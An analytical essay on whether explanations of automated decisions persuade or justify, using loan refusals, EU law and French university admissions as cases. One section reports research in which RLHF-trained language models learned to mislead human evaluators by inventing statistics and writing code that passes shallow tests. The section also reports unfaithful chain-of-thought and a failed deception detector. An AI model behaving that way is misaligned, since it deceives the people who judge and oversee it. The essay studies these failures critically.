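Nobody seems to have tested this properly. Yurrita and colleagues' 2023 experiment only described an appeal. Vaccaro and colleagues studied appeals directly and, according to Yurrita and colleagues, found that none of their designs made people think the decisions were fairer. The dialogue game about beer and basketball gave people no way to argue back and included no wrong predictions for them to detect.

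The most relevant study, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), used a game-like experiment with systems of different accuracy. Participants were more accepting of even the less accurate system if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, and they often equated understandable decisions with fair ones. The result is tentative because the sample was moderate in size and trust was self-reported. But it raises the possibility that a chance to object works partly by reassuring people. If being able to challenge a decision raises acceptance of good and bad systems alike, acceptance after a challenge is no better evidence of legitimacy than acceptance of an explanatory letter.

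A proper test would use people with a real stake in a decision. Researchers would make some of the refusals wrong by planting an error in the record. Half of the rightly refused and half of the wrongly refused would get a letter, and the rest would get a hearing with someone who can reverse the decision. The researchers would then compare acceptance between the rightly and wrongly refused. They would also have to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the review. Suppose a reviewer looks at all thousand refusals from the first example and reverses 150 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 850 that remain, 800 are right, so the review has raised the share of correct refusals from 80% to 94% before any applicants are asked whether they agree.

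If the reviewer looks only at cases in which someone objects, the first letter strongly affects how many wrong refusals are reviewed. When 70% of the 200 people wrongly refused accept the letter, only 60 complain. Even a perfect reviewer then leaves 140 wrong refusals standing, and all 140 people have said they accept the refusal.

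## Can a persuasive explanation be kept truthful?

In the last example, 140 people accept a refusal that was wrong. Some of their letters may cite something false, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer. But a bank can also get a bad decision accepted using only true statements, because it chooses which ones to send. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think this freedom makes post-hoc explanations pointless or even harmful for someone in our applicant's position.

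Explanations can be given in cooperative or adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. Examples include engineers debugging their own model and a company building a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank would prefer one that gives her nothing to challenge. How often the two sides meet also matters. An adviser who gives bad explanations to a regular client will eventually lose her trust, but a refused applicant may never deal with the bank again.

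### Several correct explanations of one refusal

The bank in our example has plenty of choice in how it explains its decision. Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant's score of 0.9 and a reference person's score, and the bank picks the reference person.

| Reference person | Their score | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical applicant | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
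| Someone with her income and no missed payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Someone with a typical income who also missed two payments | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

Every row is a correct computation. The bank could use the last row to write: "Compared with similar applicants, the only thing that raised your score was your low income." The applicant might spend a year finding a better-paid job and apply again. If the missed payments were still on her record, she would score 0.7 and the bank would refuse her again. She would also have no reason to mention her illness, because the bank did not mention the missed payments.

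Bordt and colleagues showed the same effect on a small artificial dataset with two groups of people. When they changed the reference from one group to the whole dataset, almost the entire contribution moved from one input to the other. The provider can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. On a German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model made it. An outsider could hardly object to a bank's choice between two equally accurate models.

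An explanation's appearance doesn't help in judging whether it is truthful either. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for its output, and that nobody can say which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. The first claim may be right, but the rows of the table don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. The letter about income misleads because "similar applicants" doesn't make clear which question is being answered. If the bank had to write "compared with other people who missed two payments", the applicant would at least learn that her missed payments were on file.

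A rule for choosing the reference person would help too. Shanklin and colleagues advise comparing a refused applicant with someone who only just qualified, which would exclude the last row because a person who scores 0.7 doesn't get the loan either. A looser rule, requiring only that the bank would approve the reference person, would allow both of the other rows, but her income contributed something in one and nothing in the other.

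Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a provider could exploit this freedom. They show several counterfactual programs' results for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the entry for other investments, another changed only the entry for a bank account, and a third found no answer. A provider can switch programs or adjust the settings. If a program uses random numbers, the provider can also run it repeatedly until it produces a convenient answer, which will still be technically correct.

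A provider might choose which explanation to give based on profit. If several changes would each get an applicant a loan, but at different interest rates, the bank could tell her about the one that earns it the most. A provider might also use explanations to exclude people. A bank could advise customers it likes to ask for a slightly smaller loan and advise the others to double their income, which would be discriminatory even if the model treated both groups alike. Goethals and colleagues add that a provider might select explanations for good motives, such as not reinforcing a stereotype, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that choice.

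### Hiding what a model uses

The best-known motive for choosing one true explanation over another is to hide discrimination. Goethals and colleagues take the term "fairwashing" from Aïvodji and colleagues, who used it in 2019 for promoting the false impression that a company's model is fair. Suppose a bank's model favours one demographic group and refuses an applicant from another. It may be true both that the applicant would have got the loan if they belonged to the favoured group and that they would have got it if they earned twice as much. The bank can send only the second explanation. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations like these, lets its user list the facts that may appear in them, so the bank can keep group membership out of every explanation by leaving it off the list.

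Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people with legal training would be misled. They asked 47 law students which facts a court should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend. The students overwhelmingly rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also built three sets of simple rules that imitated its predictions. Each of 41 students then saw either the classifier or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

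| What students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

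The last set of rules can omit race and still match 98% of the predictions because other facts in the files are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. If two facts always occur together, a model that uses one of them makes the same predictions on real cases as a rule that uses the other. In the dispute over COMPAS, by contrast, the imitation used race, while the tool itself may not have. A bank's claim that its explanations have "98% fidelity" therefore doesn't show which facts its model uses.

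The law students' rules deceive by giving a false account of how the classifier works, while the letter about income truthfully describes the bank's model but leaves out the comparison. A ban on unfaithful explanations would prohibit the rules but not the letter.

### Reasons the decision-maker does not hold

An argument can also mislead when its description of the system is both true and complete. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company tells rejected applicants that it hires people who live nearby to support the local economy. This accurately describes what the software does, and the stated aim is respectable. But the company may be using addresses to avoid hiring people who are poorer or from ethnic minorities. Tajouri and colleagues call such a justification strategic because the company gives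 reasons that applicants will find acceptable instead of its true ones.

Looking at how the company treats other applicants might expose its motive, which testing the software can't do. If the company wanted to hire locally, it would welcome an applicant from a poor street just across the neighbourhood's boundary. If it rejects her and accepts someone who lives further away, on the far side of the affluent area, the stated reason does not explain its behaviour.

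Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, think the problem goes deeper than dishonest providers. They ask why legal systems make people give reasons at all, and find four purposes:

- Reasons improve decisions, because an official who will have to justify a decision takes more care over it.
- Reasons help the person affected to prepare an appeal.
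- Giving reasons respects people as autonomous agents, including the official who gives them.
- Reasons strengthen the official's authority, since people more readily accept a decision that comes with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the first purpose fails when a machine decides, because a model doesn't slow down when someone will read an explanation of its output, and it has no reputation to protect. They think methods such as SHAP give experts a clue to investigate but offer most other people nothing they can use in an appeal, and they doubt that a machine's explanation can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. They find it alarming that only the last purpose remains, because a program that writes fluently can lend authority to any decision, including a wrong one. They also cite a 2017 survey by Nunes and Jannach, in which research on explanations that make systems transparent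 had levelled off or declined while research on explanations that persuade people or win their trust had grown sharply.

This is a strong objection to letting one program decide and another explain, but a weaker one to asking the bank's managers for an argument. The managers chose the cut-off of 0.6 and decided to count missed payments whatever their cause. If they had to defend those choices to the people they refuse, they might make them more carefully. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that explanations could influence the people around a model, but they expect the effect to be small and say it needs more study. They also underrate how much a simple explanation can help with an appeal. Our applicant may be unable to read a chart of Shapley values, but if a letter lists two missed payments and she missed only one, she knows what to complain about.

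### Rewarding a language model for approval

A bank could train a language model to write refusal letters that people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of training can teach a model to mislead people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

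In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They trained one version using a predictor of how people judge such arguments, and another using a more general predictor of which chatbot answers people prefer. Then 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes per question to judge whether the model's answer was right. They could consult the passage and earned more money for correct judgements. In another experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a model-written program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

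| Task | Wrong answers people approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, predictor of judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general predictor | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. On the reading questions with the first predictor, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They were trying, since they used their full three minutes both before and after the training.

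Before training, the model often defended its wrong answers badly, for example by starting with one answer and ending with the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, selected passages from the text that supported its answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try, and its code became harder to read. Nobody had asked either model to deceive anyone. A letter-writing model could also learn to deceive applicants if the bank rewarded it whenever an applicant didn't complain.

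These were small models by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters, and a loan applicant has more than three minutes. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the model got better at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So training makes a model deceptive when it rewards wrong answers that people approve of. A bank could instead reward the model that writes its letters for statements that match the applicant's file and the scoring model's behaviour. This would not teach it to recognise an unjust policy, because the policy appears in neither the file nor the scoring model's behaviour.

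Explanations can mislead people even when their writer has had no special training. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether each headline was true, sometimes wrongly, and they could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. According to an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively.

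The titles emphasise another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower her rating much further when an honest system agrees with her. The comparison with verdicts given without explanations doesn't have this problem, and is closer to the bank's choice between sending a reason and sending none.

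Neither a habit of careful thinking nor knowledge of the topic reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it. But people believed false headlines less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it had been true. The 205 participants in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) showed little resistance, reporting nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in sound explanations of right ones.

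Even if a bank has one language model make the decision and write out its reasoning as it goes, the written steps are only an explanation and may not be faithful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that language models can produce step-by-step reasoning that systematically misrepresents why they gave an answer. If such a model wrote "two missed payments, therefore high risk", the bank would still have to change the missed payments in the file and see whether the answer changed.

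### What sincerity would require

Defenders of persuasion can reply that they never meant to allow any of this. Habermas's condition that speakers must mean what they say already rules out the company's story about the local economy. The reply is fair, but it needs a definition of sincerity that works for organisations, where people can have different beliefs about the same decision. A bank's managers may have set the limit at 0.6 to reduce losses, while the person who writes the letters sincerely believes that it protects customers from debt.

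One way to define sincerity is by what the bank does in other cases. On this definition, the bank is sincere about a reason only if it also acts on that reason when doing so costs it money. If it tells our applicant that she couldn't afford the instalments but lends to people with the same income and a clean record, it fails this test, whatever the writer of the letter believes.

Sincerity also has to cover omissions, because the letter about income is sincere in the narrow sense. Tajouri and colleagues mention the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say enough. The letter is truthful but doesn't say enough. A stricter rule could require the bank to mention every fact that would have changed the decision if it alone had been different. The letter would then have to mention the missed payments, because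 without them our applicant would have got the loan, but it could leave out her income. The rule would need an addition for cases in which either of two facts is enough for a refusal.

An honest bank can use such rules to write its letters, but they do little for an applicant who suspects her bank is dishonest, because she can't see how it treated other applicants.

### Checking the letter against records

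She can check what the letter says about her, as long as it gives specific facts. If it says that she earns 900 euros and missed two payments, she can compare this with her payslips and bank statements. She doesn't need expertise or access to the model, and she may be the only person who can notice that a payment on file isn't hers.

Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that people need time to use a record as well as access to it. Their participants had the whole passage and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. The applicant is in a better position because her file is short, she already knows most of it, and she can spend an evening on it.

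But she can't use her records to find out how much the missed payments counted, whether the model also used her address, or whether the bank excuses other customers who have been ill. She could learn some of this from the bank's own records, but she would normally need someone with the power to demand them for her. A stored copy of the model and of her file would let someone recompute the score of 0.9, and a dated policy document would show whether the limit was 0.6 before she applied.

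### Independent audit

An auditor might be able to check whether the bank's explanations fit its model, but this requires submitting files to the model and seeing the results. Bordt and colleagues think an auditor with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, because the auditor can then look for discrimination without relying on explanations that the bank selected.

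For discrimination this is convincing. If an auditor only measured how well the last set of rules imitated the classifier that the law students saw, she would find 98% agreement and might approve the rules. But if she took a defendant's file, changed only the race, and found that the classifier's prediction changed, she would know that the rules had left something out. She would have to choose her test files carefully, because invented files that looked nothing like real ones might mislead her. Explanation methods often create such unlikely files, and Goethals and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that developers can modify a biased model so that LIME and SHAP make it look harmless while it stays biased on real cases.

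With full access to the code and the training data, she could check that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly, but she still would not know which of several reasonable methods it should have used. Goethals and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on standard methods, with input from the people affected. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings, which would make it harder to change these from one letter to the next. They also want auditors with no stake in the result, and more use of readable models for important decisions.

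Auditors can't rely on a simple detector of deceptive language models either. One method, which uses a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model, which had learned to mislead people as a by-product of ordinary training, it did little better than guessing.

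Bordt and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that explanations become useless once someone can query the model. If a clerk entered an applicant's monthly income as 900 euros instead of 1,900, the model correctly scores a wrong file, and no number of test files will reveal the mistake. The applicant will notice it at once when she reads "You earn 900 euros a month" in her letter. Letters therefore let individuals find errors in their own files that audits, which find faults affecting many people, would miss. Our applicant can't commission an audit, but she benefits if a regulator does.

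### An informed opponent

In court, the prosecution and the defence each have their own lawyer. Some researchers hope to keep language models honest in a similar way, by having two of them argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one invents a statistic, the other can strengthen its case by pointing that out. Wen and colleagues list debate as one possible aid for human evaluators and cite two studies with positive results in their titles, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024).

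If the second title is right, skill in persuasion isn't the problem in itself. The model that Wen and colleagues trained had no opponent, and neither does the bank when it writes to an applicant. But they did not test whether an opponent would have helped their participants, and they point out that most research on such aids hasn't tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. An opponent could expose an invented statistic about borrowers, but that wouldn't settle how much an illness should excuse.

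An opponent also needs information that the bank would rather leave out. A debt adviser or a chatbot that has seen only the letter about income can criticise its wording, but can't know that missed payments would have led to a refusal even with a typical income. In a debate between models about a text, both models can read it, but the bank's opponent would need the applicant's file and permission to query the scoring model.

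Lakkaraju and Bastani's follow-up experiment suggests that the right to ask questions might achieve much of this. Six more law students explored the biased classifier through an interactive program, which let them ask, for instance, how the classifier made predictions for defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, compared with 88% of those who had seen the most misleading rules. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the program gave truthful answers, which a bank's program might not do.

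Our applicant could do something similar without an expert. If she gets the letter about income, she can ask, "Would you have lent me the money if I had earned a typical income?" The true answer is no, and she would learn from it that the letter left something out. She can then ask what else would have had to be different, and learn about the missed payments. The bank could lie, but lying is riskier than omitting something because anyone who later ran the model on her file with a typical income would discover the lie.

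She would learn more by finding other applicants. Bordt and colleagues mention that people can pool the decisions and explanations they have received. If someone with the same income and a clean record got a loan, the bank can't easily claim that it refused her because of her income. But she can collect such cases only from people willing to share them, while the bank has all of them on file. The law determines how much the bank has to tell her when she asks.

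## What European law requires, and the case of French university admissions

If our applicant lives in the European Union and asks why the bank refused her, the bank has to describe how it used her data, in words she can follow. She can then contest the refusal. Lawyers disagree about whether the bank must also show that it was right to refuse her, but no EU law requires it to convince her.

### The right to an explanation

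The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Article 22(3) gives them the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. These rights apply when the company needs the automated decision for a contract or has the person's consent. If a statute authorises the decision instead, the statute must provide safeguards.

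These rights cover only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Tajouri and colleagues consider such decisions rare, since most systems only make recommendations. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Łukasz Górski in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the ruling means that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid these GDPR obligations by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates.

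The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71 of its preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but don't create obligations. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR contained no such right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice found that it does contain one.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked how, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic it had used. The agency challenged the order, but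 a court found in October 2019 that it had not told her enough. The agency told her nothing more, but the Viennese authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had already complied. CK challenged this decision in a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that the agency disclose the data about CK, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

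The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the court in Vienna could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt had gone on to propose with Chris Russell.

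The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If a bank's model relied on an applicant's address, the bank can't satisfy Article 15(1)(h) with an argument about her missed payments, however good. Reasons that played no part in an automated decision can therefore supplement a description of how it was made, but they can't replace it.

Under the ruling, our applicant could object to the earlier letter in which the bank wrote that only her low income had raised her score "compared with similar applicants". The CJEU requires an explanation from which she can understand which of her data the bank used, and that letter conceals the missed payments. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the bank used the data. A letter telling her that the bank used her income and payment record, and that it would have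 granted the loan without the missed payments, would probably pass. The limit of 0.6 is arguably one of the principles the bank applied, so the bank may have to tell her about it, though the judgment doesn't require the bank to defend it.

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do that properly unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision". Those reasons explain the decision, but they need not show that it was right. The GDPR thus requires a description so that people can contest the decision.

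CK's experience shows how weak this can be in practice. She can't easily test whether the agency's account is true. If the agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. This is better than the Austrian rule that the CJEU rejected, under which a trade secret normally defeated her request. But in February 2025, more than five years after the first court ruled in her favour, the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

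### Consumer credit and high-risk AI

Two newer laws extend the right to an explanation to decisions in which a human takes part. The table compares them with the GDPR.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can learn | How she can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, its significance and the likely consequences | Ask for human intervention, give her view, contest the decision |
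| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing of personal data plays a part in assessing her creditworthiness | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | Give her view, ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on a listed high-risk system, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The article gives her no right to contest the decision |

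The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply through national law from 20 November 2026, covers our applicant even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 18(3) requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If the explanation reveals that the model used her address, she can argue that the bank broke this rule. She could not make that argument if the bank had given her only reasons it thought she would accept.

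Article 86 excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, allows for exemptions in EU or national law, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers that. This is true of ordinary consumer loans, but the directive excludes mortgages, so Article 86 could still help someone whose mortgage application a loan officer refused based on an AI system's score.

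The date when Article 86 starts to matter is less clear. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, therefore advises companies to check the date of each obligation separately.

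On that approach, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the postponed rules. A company could argue that until then no system is high-risk in the sense Article 86 requires.

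The Omnibus also extended the exemption for older systems. The Act now applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off was previously August 2026, so a company that introduced a system that October would have owed explanations under Article 86 immediately. Read literally, the new wording exempts that company until it significantly changes the system's design. A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly, but someone refused in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems intended for their use into compliance.

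### Whether an explanation must include a justification

None of these laws uses the word "justification" for what the organisation owes the person, which Tajouri and colleagues see as a gap. The AI Act is meant to ensure accountability, which in legal theory often means showing that a decision meets established standards, but it does not require a decision-maker to show this to the person affected.

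Górski thinks courts can close the gap by reading the law broadly, so that the explanation a lender owes already includes a legal justification. A letter to our applicant might state the facts about her income and payments, cite the directive's rule that a lender may grant credit only if the consumer is likely to repay, and conclude that the bank had to refuse her.

The strongest argument for the broad reading is that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, and for that they need arguments, which weights or formulas don't supply. Górski compares the bank to a Polish judge who consults an expert. The judge usually follows the expert's opinion, but can't justify a judgment by writing only that the expert has decided. A bank that buys scores from an agency should likewise have to say more than that the score was bad.

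Górski also appeals to GDPR guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses. Under these, companies should say which categories of data they use, why they consider these pertinent, how they build a profile, why it is relevant and how they use it in the decision. To answer the two "why" questions, the bank does have to give reasons in favour of its method. But the CJEU quotes another passage from the guidelines, according to which a company should tell people the rationale behind the decision "or the criteria relied on". If the criteria are enough, the bank can list missed payments as a criterion without defending their use.

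Górski also gives the example of the Berlin data protection authority, apparently the first to demand a justification for automated decisions. In 2023 it fined a bank 300,000 euros for refusing to tell a customer with a good income why it had rejected his credit card application. The authority found that the bank had not disclosed the data it used, the factors it considered or its grounds for refusing him. The bank could have disclosed all of this without arguing that its policy was fair.

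Several courts have read the GDPR much more narrowly. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Other national courts have held that people needn't receive enough information to recalculate their scores. In the SCHUFA case the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, wanted both the general weights and the reasons for the individual result.

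*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which Górski doesn't discuss, makes the narrowest reading hard to defend. The CJEU describes a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, and a table of average weights doesn't explain CK's result. But the judgment gives little support to the broad reading either, because a lender complies by accurately describing the principles it applied, even if those principles are bad.

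This leaves a problem that the broad reading would solve. Suppose the bank's written policy excuses payments missed through illness, but nobody built the exception into the model. A faithful account of the principles the bank actually applied would omit the exception, so the applicant would lack the one fact that would win her case. If the bank also had to set out the relevant legal and contractual provisions, as Górski proposes, she would learn of the exception.

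Górski calls justification persuasive, but wants it mainly to help the consumer act. Even under this proposal, a bank that sent the consumer a sound legal justification would have done its duty whether or not she agreed with it.

### How France allocates university places

Tajouri and colleagues use French university admissions as their case study. The national law that governs these admissions does refer to justification. Universities traditionally admitted anyone with the baccalauréat, the school-leaving qualification, while the elite grandes écoles selected students by examination. From 2009, school-leavers ranked up to 24 choices on a national platform called Admission Post-Bac. In oversubscribed subjects such as medicine, law, psychology and sport, universities often had to draw lots between equally good candidates. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court,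 found that the lotteries had no legal basis. The government replaced the platform with Parcoursup in 2018.

On Parcoursup, candidates submit up to ten unranked choices between January and March. Each course then ranks its candidates. Some universities do this by hand, while others use a local algorithm. From May to July, candidates receive answers and make their final choice. A separate platform, Monmaster, handles applications for master's degrees.

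Parcoursup matches candidates to places with a method derived from the 1962 Gale–Shapley algorithm. Suppose a law course and a psychology course have one place each, and three people apply to both. Law ranks them Ana, Ben, Chloé, and psychology ranks them Ana, Chloé, Ben. Both courses offer Ana a place. She accepts psychology, so law offers its place to Ben, and Chloé gets nothing. The result is stable, meaning no candidate and course would both prefer each other to the outcome they got. Chloé would take either place, but each course has filled its place with someone it ranked above her.

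A description of the algorithm is of little use to Chloé, because the algorithm takes the rankings as given and she wants to know why the law department preferred Ben. Only the department can tell her. Even a perfect answer would not get her a place, because with three candidates and two places, someone has to miss out however the courses rank them.

### What a rejected candidate can find out

Under the French Education Code, a rejected candidate who asks can learn the criteria and methods the university used to examine her application, and the educational reasons that "justify" the decision. This requirement goes further than the GDPR, at least in its wording.

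The law originally kept this information from everyone else. A student union, the Union nationale des étudiants de France, challenged the restriction, and the Constitutional Council ruled on 3 April 2020. The Council accepted that the secrecy of the selection committees' discussions could justify limits on disclosure, but held that the public must have some access once the admissions round is over. Each institution therefore has to publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied on algorithms. This comes close to what Lazar thinks public bodies owe a political community. It is less useful to an individual, because Chloé can read that the law department considered grades and motivation but still not know why she ranked below Ben.

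The Council also observed that universities may not leave a decision entirely to an algorithm, because a committee has to assess each application on its merits. This seems to put Parcoursup outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. If a committee merely approved the ranking its software produced, a candidate could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the decision was solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act suits such cases better, and Annex III lists systems used for admission to education. But public universities have until 2030 to comply, and the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to a spreadsheet that averages grades by a fixed formula.

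Tajouri and colleagues report that, in practice, most rejected candidates get a standard reply, sometimes generated by a local algorithm. Much of their evidence comes from *Contester Parcoursup* (2024), a book by Annabelle Allouch and Delphine Espagno-Abadie. A single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests a year, and the book describes how universities respond with wording their legal and academic offices have prepared in advance.

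Candidates can also go to a regional commission under the head of the local education administration. Tajouri and colleagues count these requests as appeals and report 23,000 in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023, without naming a source. The commissions exist mainly to find places for candidates who have no offer, so many of these candidates may have wanted a place somewhere more than an explanation of why a particular course rejected them.

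Some replies hide the real reason for a rejection. According to Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, the rules forbid universities to select master's students by their grades, but the director of one law programme admitted doing so. Monmaster then records the rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory", while those admitted are "excellent". One woman with a very respectable record and internships in the profession was rejected from a master's in notarial law. She felt that the university had ignored her experience, her motivation and her plan to become a notary. If the department did select by grades, she was right, but she could not have learned this from the word "satisfactory".

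### The replies under the four models

Tajouri and colleagues judge these replies by their four models of explanation and justification, and find that nearly all of them fail. The education ministry offers technical help that mostly explains how the algorithm works, while candidates want advice on which courses they could realistically apply for. The ministry also points out that Parcoursup complies with the law, which most rejected candidates don't dispute. They believe that a good student deserves the course of her choice, and a norm-oriented justification that cites the law doesn't address that norm.

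In the expressive model, a justification appeals to values that the recipient shares. The ministry values an efficient match between preferences and places, but many families value individual recognition. Some parents complained that everyone hides behind the algorithm, and others that an impersonal process belittled their child. The communicative model requires dialogue, but candidates seldom get to talk to anyone, so the system produces no communicative justification. Tajouri and colleagues want the system's designers to make that dialogue possible.

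Their own evidence complicates this recommendation. The candidates wanted contact with staff both to understand the rejection and to convince the staff that they deserved a place. A conversation in which only the university did the persuading would not satisfy the second wish, which is closer to contesting the decision than to the idea that an explanation should win the recipient's acceptance.

The conflict over merit may not be a failure of explanation either. The head of a psychology department told Allouch and Espagno-Abadie that relying on grades instead of motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams", and admitted that very good candidates could be turned away for lack of places. If the department honestly told one of them that she was good enough but others ranked higher, and that to save time it had not considered her motivation, she would have good reason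 to be angry.

### What the case can show

Surveys show dissatisfaction with Parcoursup, though less than one might expect. Tajouri and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the polling company IFOP in which 83% of respondents found the platform stressful, and a 2019 survey by the Observatoire de la vie étudiante, which studies student life, in which 27% of students found it unfair. Stress is a poor measure of legitimacy, since a fair competitive examination can also be stressful. Whether students find the platform unfair is more relevant to its perceived legitimacy, and most of those surveyed did not call it unfair. But a survey of students may miss people who never got a place, and they have the most reason to complain.

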